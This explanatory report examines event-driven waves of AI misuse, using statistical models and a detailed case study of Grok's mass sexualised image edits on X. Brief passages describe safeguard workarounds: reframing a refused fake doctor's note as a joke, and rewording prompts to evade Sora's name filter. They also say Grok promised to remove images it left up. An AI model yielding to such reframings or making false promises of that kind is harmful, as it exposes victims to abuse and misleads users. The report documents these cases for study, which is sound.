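# Events that prompt many unrelated people to misuse AI at the same time

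## What would it mean for unrelated people to misuse AI at the same time?

If an AI company receives a thousand abusive requests spread evenly over a year, it gets fewer than three a day, and one employee can review each day's requests in a morning. If the same thousand arrive in a single week, the company gets about 143 a day, and that employee will still be reviewing them long after the week ends. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the requests were spread out or arrived together.

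Requests to misuse AI can cluster when an event gives many people a reason or a means to misuse it within the same few days. Commonly suspected triggers are wars, elections, financial panics, newly published security flaws and newly released AI models. The people who respond may never have met, and many don't know that anyone else is responding. The extent of the clustering varies by type of event, and any claim about it depends on what someone counted and what they compared the count with, so the terms need careful definition.

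### Terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to do harm. It differs from harm that a system does against its user's wishes, as when a chatbot invents a drug dose and the user trusts it. Researchers draw roughly the same line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions and systemic risks. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, a Google study of press reports, exclude accidents and malfunctions but include attacks on AI systems themselves. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used a broader definition, covering every practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. These differences affect counts. For example, Marchal and colleagues describe a grey area, which includes some political outreach and self-promotion,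 where the use is neither openly malicious nor a clear breach of a tool's terms of service. Two observers who treat that area differently will report different totals for the same week.

An actor is a person, or a group acting as a unit, that decides to misuse the system. A trigger is an event that raises the chance of misuse for many actors at once. A wave is a period in which one kind of misuse runs far above its usual rate, or baseline. The definition covers one kind at a time because a sharp rise in fake battlefield footage may not change the rate of voice-cloning fraud.

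Epidemiologists distinguish between an outbreak and a cluster. CDC's *Lesson 6*, part of a training course from the US public health agency, defines an outbreak as more cases of a disease than expected in a given area or group over a given period. Investigators usually take the expected number from the previous few weeks or months, or from a comparable period in the previous few years. AI misuse often can't be compared with previous years, since an image generator released eight months ago, for example, has no data from a year earlier. "Cluster" is a weaker term for cases that lie close together in time and place. NWCPHP's *Epidemiology Glossary*, from a public health training centre in the United States, adds that the expected number for a cluster is frequently unknown. A burst of AI misuse in the news is a cluster in this sense until someone establishes how many cases were expected.

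### Common cause, contagion and coordination

People can end up misusing AI in the same week through a common cause, contagion or coordination. With a common cause, many actors respond separately to one event. For example, two strangers in different countries hear that a war has begun, and each makes a fake video of a missile strike that evening. With contagion, people see misuse and copy it, as when a teenager sees a faked nude of a celebrity in a group chat and then makes one of a classmate. With coordination, actors move together because they agreed to or because someone directed them. The members of a forum might agree to flood a rival site with AI-made images at noon on Saturday.

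National Geographic's encyclopedia entry on epidemics divides them into common-source and propagated, which roughly correspond to common cause and contagion. In a common-source epidemic, a contaminated well can make a whole street ill without anyone infecting a neighbour. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar scheme for cyber risks. Idiosyncratic risks strike each firm independently, while systematic risks strike many firms through something they share, such as the same server software. Systemic risks spread through contagion, as worm-type malware does, or arise from strategic interaction. Because this scheme puts contagion and strategy in one class, it has no separate class for coordination. A separate class is useful for AI misuse because an organised campaign, unlike misuse with a common cause, has organisers whom a platform can look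 for.

Real waves of misuse will often have several causes. A war may prompt the first fakes, which other people then copy, while a government's propagandists follow their own schedule.

Triggers also differ in how much notice people get. People know the date of a scheduled trigger, such as an election, in advance, but an unscheduled one, such as the outbreak of a war, comes without notice. Sometimes only one party knows the date. A company knows when it will release a model, but the fact-checkers and victims' helplines that deal with the results may learn of the release from the news.

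### What a trigger changes

A triggering event can give people a motive, the means or an opportunity to misuse AI. War mainly gives them a motive. People want to help their own side, frighten the other, or earn advertising money from viewers eager for footage.

A new model can give many people the means to misuse AI at once. Brundage and colleagues forecast in 2018 that AI would lower the cost of attacks, which would let more actors carry them out, more often and against more targets. They had in mind a gradual change over years, but a launch can bring about some of it in an afternoon, particularly where misuse never took much skill. Marchal and colleagues studied 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that most of the misuse exploited easily available features and took minimal technical expertise. If a tool is that easy to abuse, almost everyone with access to it could misuse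 it on the first day.

An event can create an opportunity for misuse by making victims easier to deceive. After a bank fails, frightened customers are more likely to believe a caller with a cloned voice who urges them to move their savings that night. The caller may have had the same software and motive a week earlier.

A single event can prompt misuse in more than one way. Marchal and colleagues collected cases of misuse that include fraudulent copies of ChatGPT and of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The launches of those chatbots gave the public new tools and gave fraudsters many potential victims who were looking for the new product. The collection also includes AI-made images shared in connection with the war between Israel and Hamas, and robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice, apparently to keep voters at home. These examples show that people misuse AI in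 connection with events, but not whether the amount of misuse rose, because a list of cases has no baseline.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a modelling study of cyberattacks, provides a useful definition for measuring the amount of misuse. Its "volume uplift" is the number of actors multiplied by the number of attempts per actor when attackers have AI, divided by the same product at the baseline. The study compares a year with AI to a year without it, but the same ratio can compare the week after a trigger with the week before. Volume rises sixfold if twice as many actors each make three times as many attempts, or if the same actors each make six times as many. Only a count of actors, or of accounts as a rough substitute, can show how much of the increase comes from new actors rather than more attempts by existing ones.

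### What chance alone would produce

Counts of misuse rise and fall even without a trigger, so identifying a wave requires knowing how much they ordinarily vary. Suppose each person has a small chance of misusing AI on a given day and decides independently of the others. The daily count then very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. In this distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

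If a platform averages 1,000 cases a day, its daily count should therefore have a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 32. About 95 days in 100 will have between 940 and 1,060 cases. A day with 1,300 cases is more than nine standard deviations above the mean, and chance would not produce one in the lifetime of any platform.

This holds even when the actors differ from one another. Independent Poisson processes with different rates add up to a Poisson process whose rate is the sum of theirs. Awiszus and colleagues use this to add up independent incidents across firms. They also let the rate vary predictably over time, so more incidents are expected on some days than on others. Each day's count is still Poisson, with that day's expected value as its mean.

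The index of dispersion reduces the benchmark to one number, the variance of a count divided by its mean. It is about 1 for independent rare events and far above 1 when events cluster. If the thousand requests in the opening example arrive independently at a steady rate over 52 weeks, the weekly count has a mean and variance of about 19, so the index is about 1. If all thousand arrive in one week and the other 51 weeks are empty, the index is about 980.

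A high index does not identify the cause of the clustering. Contagion and coordination both raise it, and statisticians have separate "self-exciting" models for events that trigger more events. A predictable weekly rhythm also raises the index unless the analyst removes it first. Even people acting independently can produce a high index if each sends many requests and the analyst counts requests instead of people. If the number of people each day follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, and each person sends 50 abusive requests, the mean is 1,000 requests a day. By the standard rule for such totals, which Awiszus and colleagues set out for insurance claims, the variance is 20 × 50², or 50,000, so the index is 50.

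Small counts cause the opposite problem. The 191 cases collected by Marchal and colleagues average about three a week. In a Poisson series with that mean, a week with seven or more cases occurs about once every 26 weeks, so a period as long as theirs should contain two or three such weeks by chance. A journalist who searched the headlines from those weeks would find an apparent trigger for each one.

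### One event that reaches everybody

The simplest way to model a trigger is to add a shock that several parties share. The classic example, Marshall and Olkin's *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (1966), describes a machine with two components and three independent streams of shocks. One stream hits only the first component, another hits only the second, and the third hits both. In the paper's basic model every shock is fatal, so a shared shock makes both components fail at the same instant, as when one jet engine explodes and destroys its neighbour. The correlation between the two lifetimes equals the rate of shared shocks divided by the total rate of shocks.

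Marshall and Olkin's model describes components that fail, so it only loosely fits a trigger that makes people act. Their second version is closer, because a shared shock can knock out both components, either one, or neither. Similarly, everyone hears of a war, and a few people act in response.

*Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009), a work on how banks model losses from fraud, error and system failure, applies this idea to counts. Each series of events combines its own independent events with events from a shared stream. If two platforms each see an average of ten incidents a month, and one of those ten comes from the shared stream, the correlation between their monthly counts is 1/10. If each shared event reaches a given platform only half the time, the covariance (an unscaled measure of how much the two counts rise and fall together) drops to a quarter,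 because a shared event contributes to it only when it reaches both platforms.

A Cox process is the best model for a trigger that raises everybody's rate of misuse for a while. The count on any given day is Poisson, but the rate varies randomly, driven by factors that all the actors share. Awiszus and colleagues suggest that one such factor is the discovery of a way to attack widely used software. In this model, a high count today makes a high count tomorrow more likely, because the shared factor is probably still present. They cite statistical evidence of this pattern in the number of cyberattacks. However, copying would produce the same pattern, so the evidence counts against independence but doesn't establish a common cause.

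### Why a tiny correlation matters

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose N actors each act on a given day with probability p. If each actor scores 1 for acting and 0 for not acting, the number who act that day is the sum of the scores. Each score has variance p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two actors' scores is r, their covariance is r × p(1 − p).

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N individuals and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so:

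Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

*Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014), a statistics paper on yes-or-no events that may be linked, contains the same derivation in standardised units. It also shows that if every pair has the same correlation, r, then r cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.00001 for a crowd of 100,000. In a large crowd, r can therefore be strongly positive but barely negative, so nearly all the surprises are bigger swings in the total.

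If N = 100,000 and p = 0.01, both invented for illustration, the mean is 1,000 cases a day. With r = 0, the standard deviation is the square root of 990, slightly under the Poisson figure of 32. With r = 0.001, the factor (1 + (N − 1)r) is about 101, and the standard deviation rises to about 316.

| Correlation r | Variance | Standard deviation | Index of dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 31 | 1 |
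| 0.00001 | 1,980 | 44 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 10,890 | 104 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 99,989 | 316 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 990,980 | 995 | 991 |

An investigator could study two people for years without noticing a correlation of 0.001 between them. The chance that both act on the same day is p² + r × p(1 − p), a relation that *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) uses for borrowers who may default together. Here the correlation raises that chance from 1.0 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. But 100,000 people form about five billion pairs, and every pair has the same small positive correlation. Independent decisions largely cancel out because one person's idle day offsets another's busy one, whereas a shared push affects everyone in the same direction. In the example, the correlation between pairs contributes about 99 per cent of the variance in the number of people who act each day.

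A correlation of 0.001 could arise if each actor has a 0.97 per cent chance of acting on 99 days in 100, and an event on the hundredth day makes everyone about 4.3 times as likely to act. The platform then sees about 970 cases on ordinary days and about 4,130 on the exceptional one. The standard deviation of 316 describes neither kind of day well. A manager who took it to mean that counts are usually within a few hundred of the mean might see nothing to contradict this for months before a day with over 3,000 more cases than the mean.

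The event doesn't have to matter to everyone, either. When correlations differ from pair to pair, the formula still holds with r as the average over all pairs. If one actor in ten follows the news closely enough to respond, those actors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, and all other pairs are uncorrelated, then the average is still 0.001, because only about one pair in a hundred consists of two actors who respond.

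Having more actors does not smooth the flow of misuse much either when their behaviour is correlated. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the relevant formula in a passage on AI monitors that share a blind spot. The variance of an average over N units is the variance of one unit multiplied by (1 − r)/N + r, where r is the correlation between any two units. As N grows, the first term vanishes and r remains. If actors were independent, going from a hundred thousand potential abusers to ten million would cut the typical daily swing from about 3 per cent of the mean to 0.3 per cent. With r = 0.001, the swing is about 31 per cent for both crowds, and each bad day is a hundred times as large for the bigger one.

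The size of r is much harder to estimate for any real kind of AI misuse. An estimate would require consistent daily counts over a period long enough to contain several triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI as well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

### How an apparent wave can mislead

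A sharp jump in a daily count may not reflect a jump in misuse. The most familiar reason is that people look harder after an event. CDC warns its investigators that reported cases can rise because of national or local awareness, new reporting procedures, a changed case definition or better diagnosis, with no change in the disease. Counts of deepfakes (images, video or recordings that use AI to show a real person or event falsely) can rise for all the same reasons. Suppose that 100 deepfakes circulate each day and observers ordinarily catch 20. A war starts, newsrooms assign more staff, readers send in whatever looks odd, and observers now catch 50. The published count is now two and a half times as high, although the number in circulation has not changed. Collections based on press reports are especially prone to this problem because editors choose what to cover. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge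 that their collection may miss covert operations and cases whose harm is less noticeable.

The second problem usually has the opposite effect, because observers can count only what they have time to examine. A fact-checking desk that can handle ten items a day will record eight when eight arrive and ten when eighty arrive, so a tenfold increase in fakes appears in its archive as a 25% increase. The limit also distorts comparisons between topics. If the desk drops its health stories to work on the war, its archive will show a rise in war fakes and a fall in medical ones, and the fall may only reflect the change in what the desk was checking.

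Displacement is harder to detect because the misuse is real and observers may have counted it correctly. The trigger has moved the misuse from another date, target or topic without adding to the total. For example, a fraudster who would have spent the week on fake investment schemes may switch to fake earthquake appeals, so earthquake scams rise while the total number of scams stays the same. Similarly, someone who meant to post a faked video of a candidate in September may hold it back until the last days before the vote. To check for displacement, an analyst has to count neighbouring topics together and look for a dip before or after the peak. Even when society as a whole is no worse off, a displaced surge can still overwhelm the moderators who handle it, such as a team that specialises in charity fraud.

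General growth in AI use can also look like a response to an event. If misuse doubles every six months along with all other AI use, any month will have four times as much misuse as the same month a year earlier. An analyst who compares this year's election with last year's quiet autumn will then find a fourfold "election effect". The analyst can correct for this by comparing the count with the level the existing trend predicted, or by dividing it by total use. CDC has long faced a similar problem in resort areas and college towns, where disease cases rise because the population does. But dividing by total use can hide the effect of a new model's launch. If a launch triples both a tool's users and the abuse, the rate per user shows no greater inclination to misuse the tool, even though moderators have three times as many cases to handle.

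## What happened when Grok's image editing was opened to everyone on X?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company run by Elon Musk, and it has a public account on X, the social network Musk also controls. If a user tags the account under someone's photo and asks for a change, the account posts the altered photo as a public reply. In late December 2025, X also added a button that let users edit any picture on the site. Over the next two weeks, the Grok account posted more than four million images, a large share of which showed women in bikinis or underwear. Outsiders could count these images because they were public, so there is strong evidence for the size of this wave but much weaker evidence for what set it off.

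### From the edit button to the blocks

People were misusing Grok in this way before the button existed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would digitally undress women in public posts on X. The button made editing quicker. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user hovered over a picture, clicked an icon, typed the change and got the result in seconds. X turned the feature on by default, offered no way to opt out, and did not notify people when someone edited their pictures.

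X had begun releasing its button for editing other people's images with Grok by 24 December 2025. PetaPixel reproduces a user's complaint about the feature from that day and a post from 25 December in which Musk invited people to try it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 25 December that X had just rolled the button out, and Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported a day later that it had reached the web version after the app. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives the release date as 29 December, which is too late. That date may come from a widely quoted count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, because the count's sample starts on 29 December.

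Musk's Christmas post showed a user adding two children to a photo of a couple. On 31 December he shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Interest in the tool rose sharply that day, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). By 3 January, the Grok account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" in a post quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). On 6 January X's head of product said that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images.

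X restricted the tool in two steps. On 8 January it began limiting image generation by the Grok account to paying users. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that by the next day, other users who asked for a picture got a reply telling them to subscribe. On 14 January, by most accounts, X added blocks that applied to paying users too. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked worldwide any edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but blocked the generation of new images of that kind only where they are illegal.

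### What the counts measured

Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. General growth in AI use can't explain such a large rise from one nine-day period to the next. Closer attention from journalists can't explain it either, because the totals come from a collection of posts, not from what people reported.

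To estimate how many of the images were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of them, from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models. One picked out images containing women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were most likely sexualised images of women.

The 14-fold rise covers images of every kind, and the investigation doesn't give the share of earlier images that were sexualised. But even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised images of women, the later 1.8 million would be almost six times as many. The true rise in such images was probably larger, because some of the earlier images must have shown other things.

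CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that the account posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65 per cent, of which 101 appeared to show children. Scaling up to the full total gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

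Those figures are less exact than they look. Sampling error alone makes the first uncertain by about 30,000 either way, which is small for a figure that size. The second is based on only 101 images, so even if CCDH classified every image correctly, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's 65 per cent is higher than the New York Times's 41 per cent largely because CCDH included men and children. Its estimate for women alone, almost two million according to The Independent, is close to the New York Times's 1.8 million.

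Nobody measured how many of the images were made without consent. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, so it could not tell which images were edits of real photos, which originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had agreed. Retellings often leave this out. For example, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, describes all three million as "non-consensual".

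The evidence on consent is indirect. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those the person who tagged Grok was not the author of the original post. Only about a quarter or more of the mentions asked for images, so the figure may not hold exactly for those, but it suggests that few people were editing their own pictures at that stage. By around 9 January, however, Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* observed that adult performers, some of them AI-generated, were driving a sizeable part of the visible feed by asking Grok to undress their own photos. A count of sexualised images therefore overstates the misuse, probably by more in the second week than in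 the first.

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images from the same eight days and used a Google model to describe them, with a manual check of 100. People in minimal attire, mostly women, appeared in 53 per cent of the images. Public figures appeared in only 6 per cent, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. The images came from requests by 8,500 different users, an average of 2.4 each. This average understates how many images the heaviest users made, because the sample includes only some of each user's images. At least 8,500 people therefore requested images of some kind, so a few obsessive accounts could not have produced them all.

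Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, from 5 to 6 January, according to Bloomberg's report in The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*. (Indicator mistakenly reports 6,700 as the total for the 24 hours.) CCDH's average over its 11 days is higher, at about 11,400 an hour. Oh may have seen only part of the account's output, used a stricter definition, or counted on a quieter day.

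News reports often compare Oh's figure with one from Bloomberg, which wrote that "the other top five websites" for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour. TechSpot took this to mean 79 for all the sites combined, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs. But it could equally mean 79 per site, or 395 an hour across five sites, which would make Grok's output about 17 times theirs. On either reading, Grok produced at least about 17 times as many of these images as those sites combined.

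A later count by Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, seems to confirm the scale but probably adds no new evidence. The company compiled 821 deepfake attacks from news reports in the first half of 2026. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* (2026) reports that these involved about 3.46 million files, and that Grok accounted for 87 per cent of the files that Resemble AI could count and attribute to a tool. If nearly all the files fall into that group, Grok's share is about three million, which matches CCDH's estimate. Most of Resemble AI's total therefore appears to be CCDH's estimate, taken from the news. The results also depend heavily on whether attacks or files are counted, since only 137 of the 821 attacks involved sexual imagery.

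### The feature, the owner or the crowd

The release of the button, Musk's posts and the sight of other people's results could each have triggered the surge. The release is the least convincing explanation on its own. The Grok account averaged about 35,000 images a day from 22 to 30 December, the nine days before Musk's bikini post, although at least some users had the button for the last seven of them. From 31 December it averaged about 490,000. If the button had been enough by itself, the surge should have begun around Christmas. It may have started slowly because X released the button in stages and people needed time to find it. The release may also have raised the count from a lower level, but no published counts from before 22 December are available to check this.

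Musk's posts fit the timing much better, but the count may have started to climb before he posted. CCDH's results imply a total of about 4.62 million images from 29 December to 8 January, while Conger and colleagues counted between 4.4 and 4.5 million from 31 December to 8 January. If both totals are right, Grok's account posted roughly 60,000 to 110,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, two or three times the average for the nine days that ended on the 30th. In that case, Musk's posts enlarged a craze that was already growing. The inference is fragile, because a 5 per cent disagreement between the two counts would be enough to explain the whole difference.

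French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report cited in Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. This suspicion is unproven. Indicator mentions a CNN report that, shortly before the wave, Musk had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. If true, this would help explain why the safeguards were weak, but it would do little to explain why so many users acted in the same week.

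Users certainly copied one another. The Grok account posted its results under the victim's photo, where later visitors could see both the image and the request behind it. Bloomberg interviewed a 23-year-old student who woke on New Year's Day to find that a stranger had used Grok to put her in a bikini, and that a second stranger had then asked for something smaller. Bouchaud found a teenager's post under which users had made a string of increasingly abusive requests. There was also some organisation, with members of Telegram groups trading tips for getting past Grok's limits. But one abuser quoted by Indicator evidently wasn't directing the crowd on X, since he complained that it would ruin the trick for everyone and should have kept it to private groups.

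Most likely, people got the idea from Musk's posts and the altered images they saw on X, and could act on it because the tool was easy to use and permissive. Totals for nine or eleven days can't show how much each factor contributed. Hourly counts for 31 December would help, particularly if they separated users who had already seen an altered image from those who had only seen Musk's post.

### What complaints and restrictions achieved

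Victims who complained to X got little help in the first weeks. The student and her friends reported the images and heard nothing back. When she reported another post by one of the men responsible, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. Others argued with the chatbot, whose replies often contained an apology and a promise to remove the image, but in many cases the image stayed up. A costume performer told Bloomberg that blocking the Grok account made no difference, and that she couldn't leave X because her work depended on it. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Requests based on copyright law apparently did work, as Indicator cites an audit in which X consistently removed non-consensual images in response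 to them.

Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure for the days after it. The State of Virginia later argued in court that the limit had not stopped anyone from making such images and "simply made that generation profitable". The clearest measurement after the restrictions comes from AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), which found that people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of the account's images on 13 and 14 January, down from about half.

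X's wider block explains only part of that fall. AI Forensics took its measurement as X was introducing the block, and some of the images may predate it. X may also have tightened its filters before it announced anything, paying users may have asked for different things, and the trend may have been fading anyway, as Indicator had predicted. The measure also misses some images. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

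The restrictions covered the Grok account on X and left Grok's own app and website largely open. On 9 January people could still generate pictures in the app without subscribing. AI Forensics found that the app and website would produce far more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, had found that people were using the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Some of the misuse on X may have moved to the app and website. People make those images in private, so outsiders can't count them, and nobody can say whether the total number of abusive images fell as steeply as the number on X.

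Months later, WIRED magazine found that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfake images and videos of famous women, including some of a member of the US Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The material disappeared soon afterwards.

### Regulators and courts

Governments reacted within days, though formal decisions have taken far longer. On 5 January a European Commission spokesman called the images illegal, and Paris prosecutors widened an existing inquiry into X to include them, as NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* reported. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok.

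The Commission opened an investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that it is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a report on them before release. Vergnolle, who has studied X's filings, writes that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. The Commission had still not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December 2026. It had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but for misleading design, poor advertising transparency and restricted access to data.

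Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation of X in January. By October it had finished gathering evidence but had not issued even a provisional view. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. Although the law did not require it, xAI, since renamed, agreed under pressure to block images of real people in revealing attire on the standalone service, and later stopped UK users from making or viewing pornography there, according to Ofcom. AI Forensics' findings on 19 January show that the first block was incomplete, or at least slow to take effect. Reuters also found Grok producing sexualised images of people after users had explicitly said that the subjects did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

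In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate deepfakes, but platforms did not have to remove them within 48 hours of a request until May 2026, four months after the wave. Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify for removal even then. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most major developers use, instructed the model to "assume good intent", and made misleading statements in January about their fixes. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a very large sum if a court counts each image as a separate violation. According to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized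 images* (2026), the company says that it acted promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the people who make such images should face prosecution.

The wave also helped produce a new EU law, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traces the ban to the outcry over Grok. Companies may not sell systems built to make such images, or systems without reasonable safeguards against making them, and deployers may not use AI systems to make them, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever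 is higher. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta to explain how people reach nudification apps through their services. The ban applies to any AI system on the EU market, so it covers Grok's app and website as well as its account on X.

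## Do other new AI models set off waves of misuse?

Grok's image editing led to millions of sexualised images in about two weeks, but there is much weaker evidence that other new models set off waves of misuse. The closest case is OpenAI's video app Sora 2. Within three weeks of its release, people had used it to make fake news clips that drew millions of views, and OpenAI had stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. For most other releases, the evidence is individual fakes and tests of what a model would produce on request, and neither shows how much misuse increased. Some kinds of misuse, such as malware that relies on AI, appear to have developed over years with no obvious link to any one launch.

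A new model also makes a before-and-after comparison harder. Nobody could make a fake with Sora 2 before 30 September 2025, so the number of Sora 2 fakes had to rise from zero. Some of them may have come from people who would otherwise have used older video generators, so finding out whether the release increased the total would require counting fake videos from every tool before and after it. Grok's wave was easier to measure because the account was already posting images before the surge.

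### Why the first days could be the worst

A new model lets people make things that they couldn't make the week before. Image generators long garbled text, which gave away many fake documents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 (also known as GPT Image 2), released on 21 April 2026, can draw a readable bank form, letterhead or boarding pass, according to LiveMint's *‘We are finished’*. In the first days after such a release, many viewers still rely on garbled text to spot fakes. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes a similar case with AI-made faces. Deceptive campaigns widely used a website that began generating portraits of non-existent people in 2019, until researchers and careful users learned to spot its typical errors.

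Curiosity and press attention also peak early, and news coverage can teach people the misuse it describes. *Тим Кук поздравил меня в Ватсапе с яблочным спасом* (AppleInsider.ru), a Russian article on faking screenshots with ChatGPT Images 2.0, includes the prompts its writer used. ChatGPT at first refused to draw a fake doctor's note but complied when the writer said it was a joke.

A company can test its safeguards before a release, but it can't foresee every wording that millions of users will try. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a safety document published with the model, that the new abilities required additional safeguards. OpenAI's Sora 2 app refused to depict Ukraine's President Zelensky by name, but on 10 October analysts got videos resembling him by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed on 15 and 16 October, which suggests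 that OpenAI had fixed the problem within days.

Detection software has trouble with new models too, because its makers train it on the output of older ones. Zewde, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild*, cite a benchmark in which detectors did substantially worse on model families they had not seen in training. They began collecting GPT-Image-2 images on the day of its release, partly because no public collection existed. Even months after Sora 2 came out, three leading chatbots failed to recognise between 78 and 95 per cent of its videos as AI-made in a test reported by The Decoder. Chatbots are not specialised detectors, but people may well ask one whether a video is real.

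The release of ChatGPT was an early example of a new model suddenly burdening people who had no part in its release. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and on 5 December the moderators of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with it. They explained that users had posted thousands of these answers, that many were wrong but looked plausible, and that volunteers could not check them all. The moderators' figure was a rough estimate, with no usual rate for comparison. Many of these users probably wanted to help or to earn reputation points on the site, so much of this was not misuse in the strict sense.

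### Why professional misuse may build slowly

People who misuse AI for profit have more to lose from an unreliable tool. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a report by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company TrendAI, examines malware that uses an AI model to write its attack code while the malware is running. The model's provider can disable the malware by cancelling its access key. If 100 infected machines request the same code, some will get versions that behave differently or don't run. Criminals can avoid needing a key by downloading the whole model onto the victim's computer, but one sample had to download 11 gigabytes for every infection, which is hard to hide. Ciancaglini and Sancho conclude that tested alternatives work better in most cases, and they expect criminal AI to improve in 2026 but not to grow explosively.

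Ciancaglini and Sancho also report that the market has settled down. New criminal chatbots once appeared almost weekly, but by the end of 2025 a few established sellers dominated, and most offered commercial models with the safeguards bypassed. AI companies released many models that year, which suggests that models can launch without setting off a visible wave of misuse. The evidence is weak because Ciancaglini and Sancho were tracking sellers and their products, so misuse by customers could have risen unnoticed. Resellers could also make adoption more sudden, because when one switches its service to a stronger commercial model, all its customers get the upgrade on the same day.

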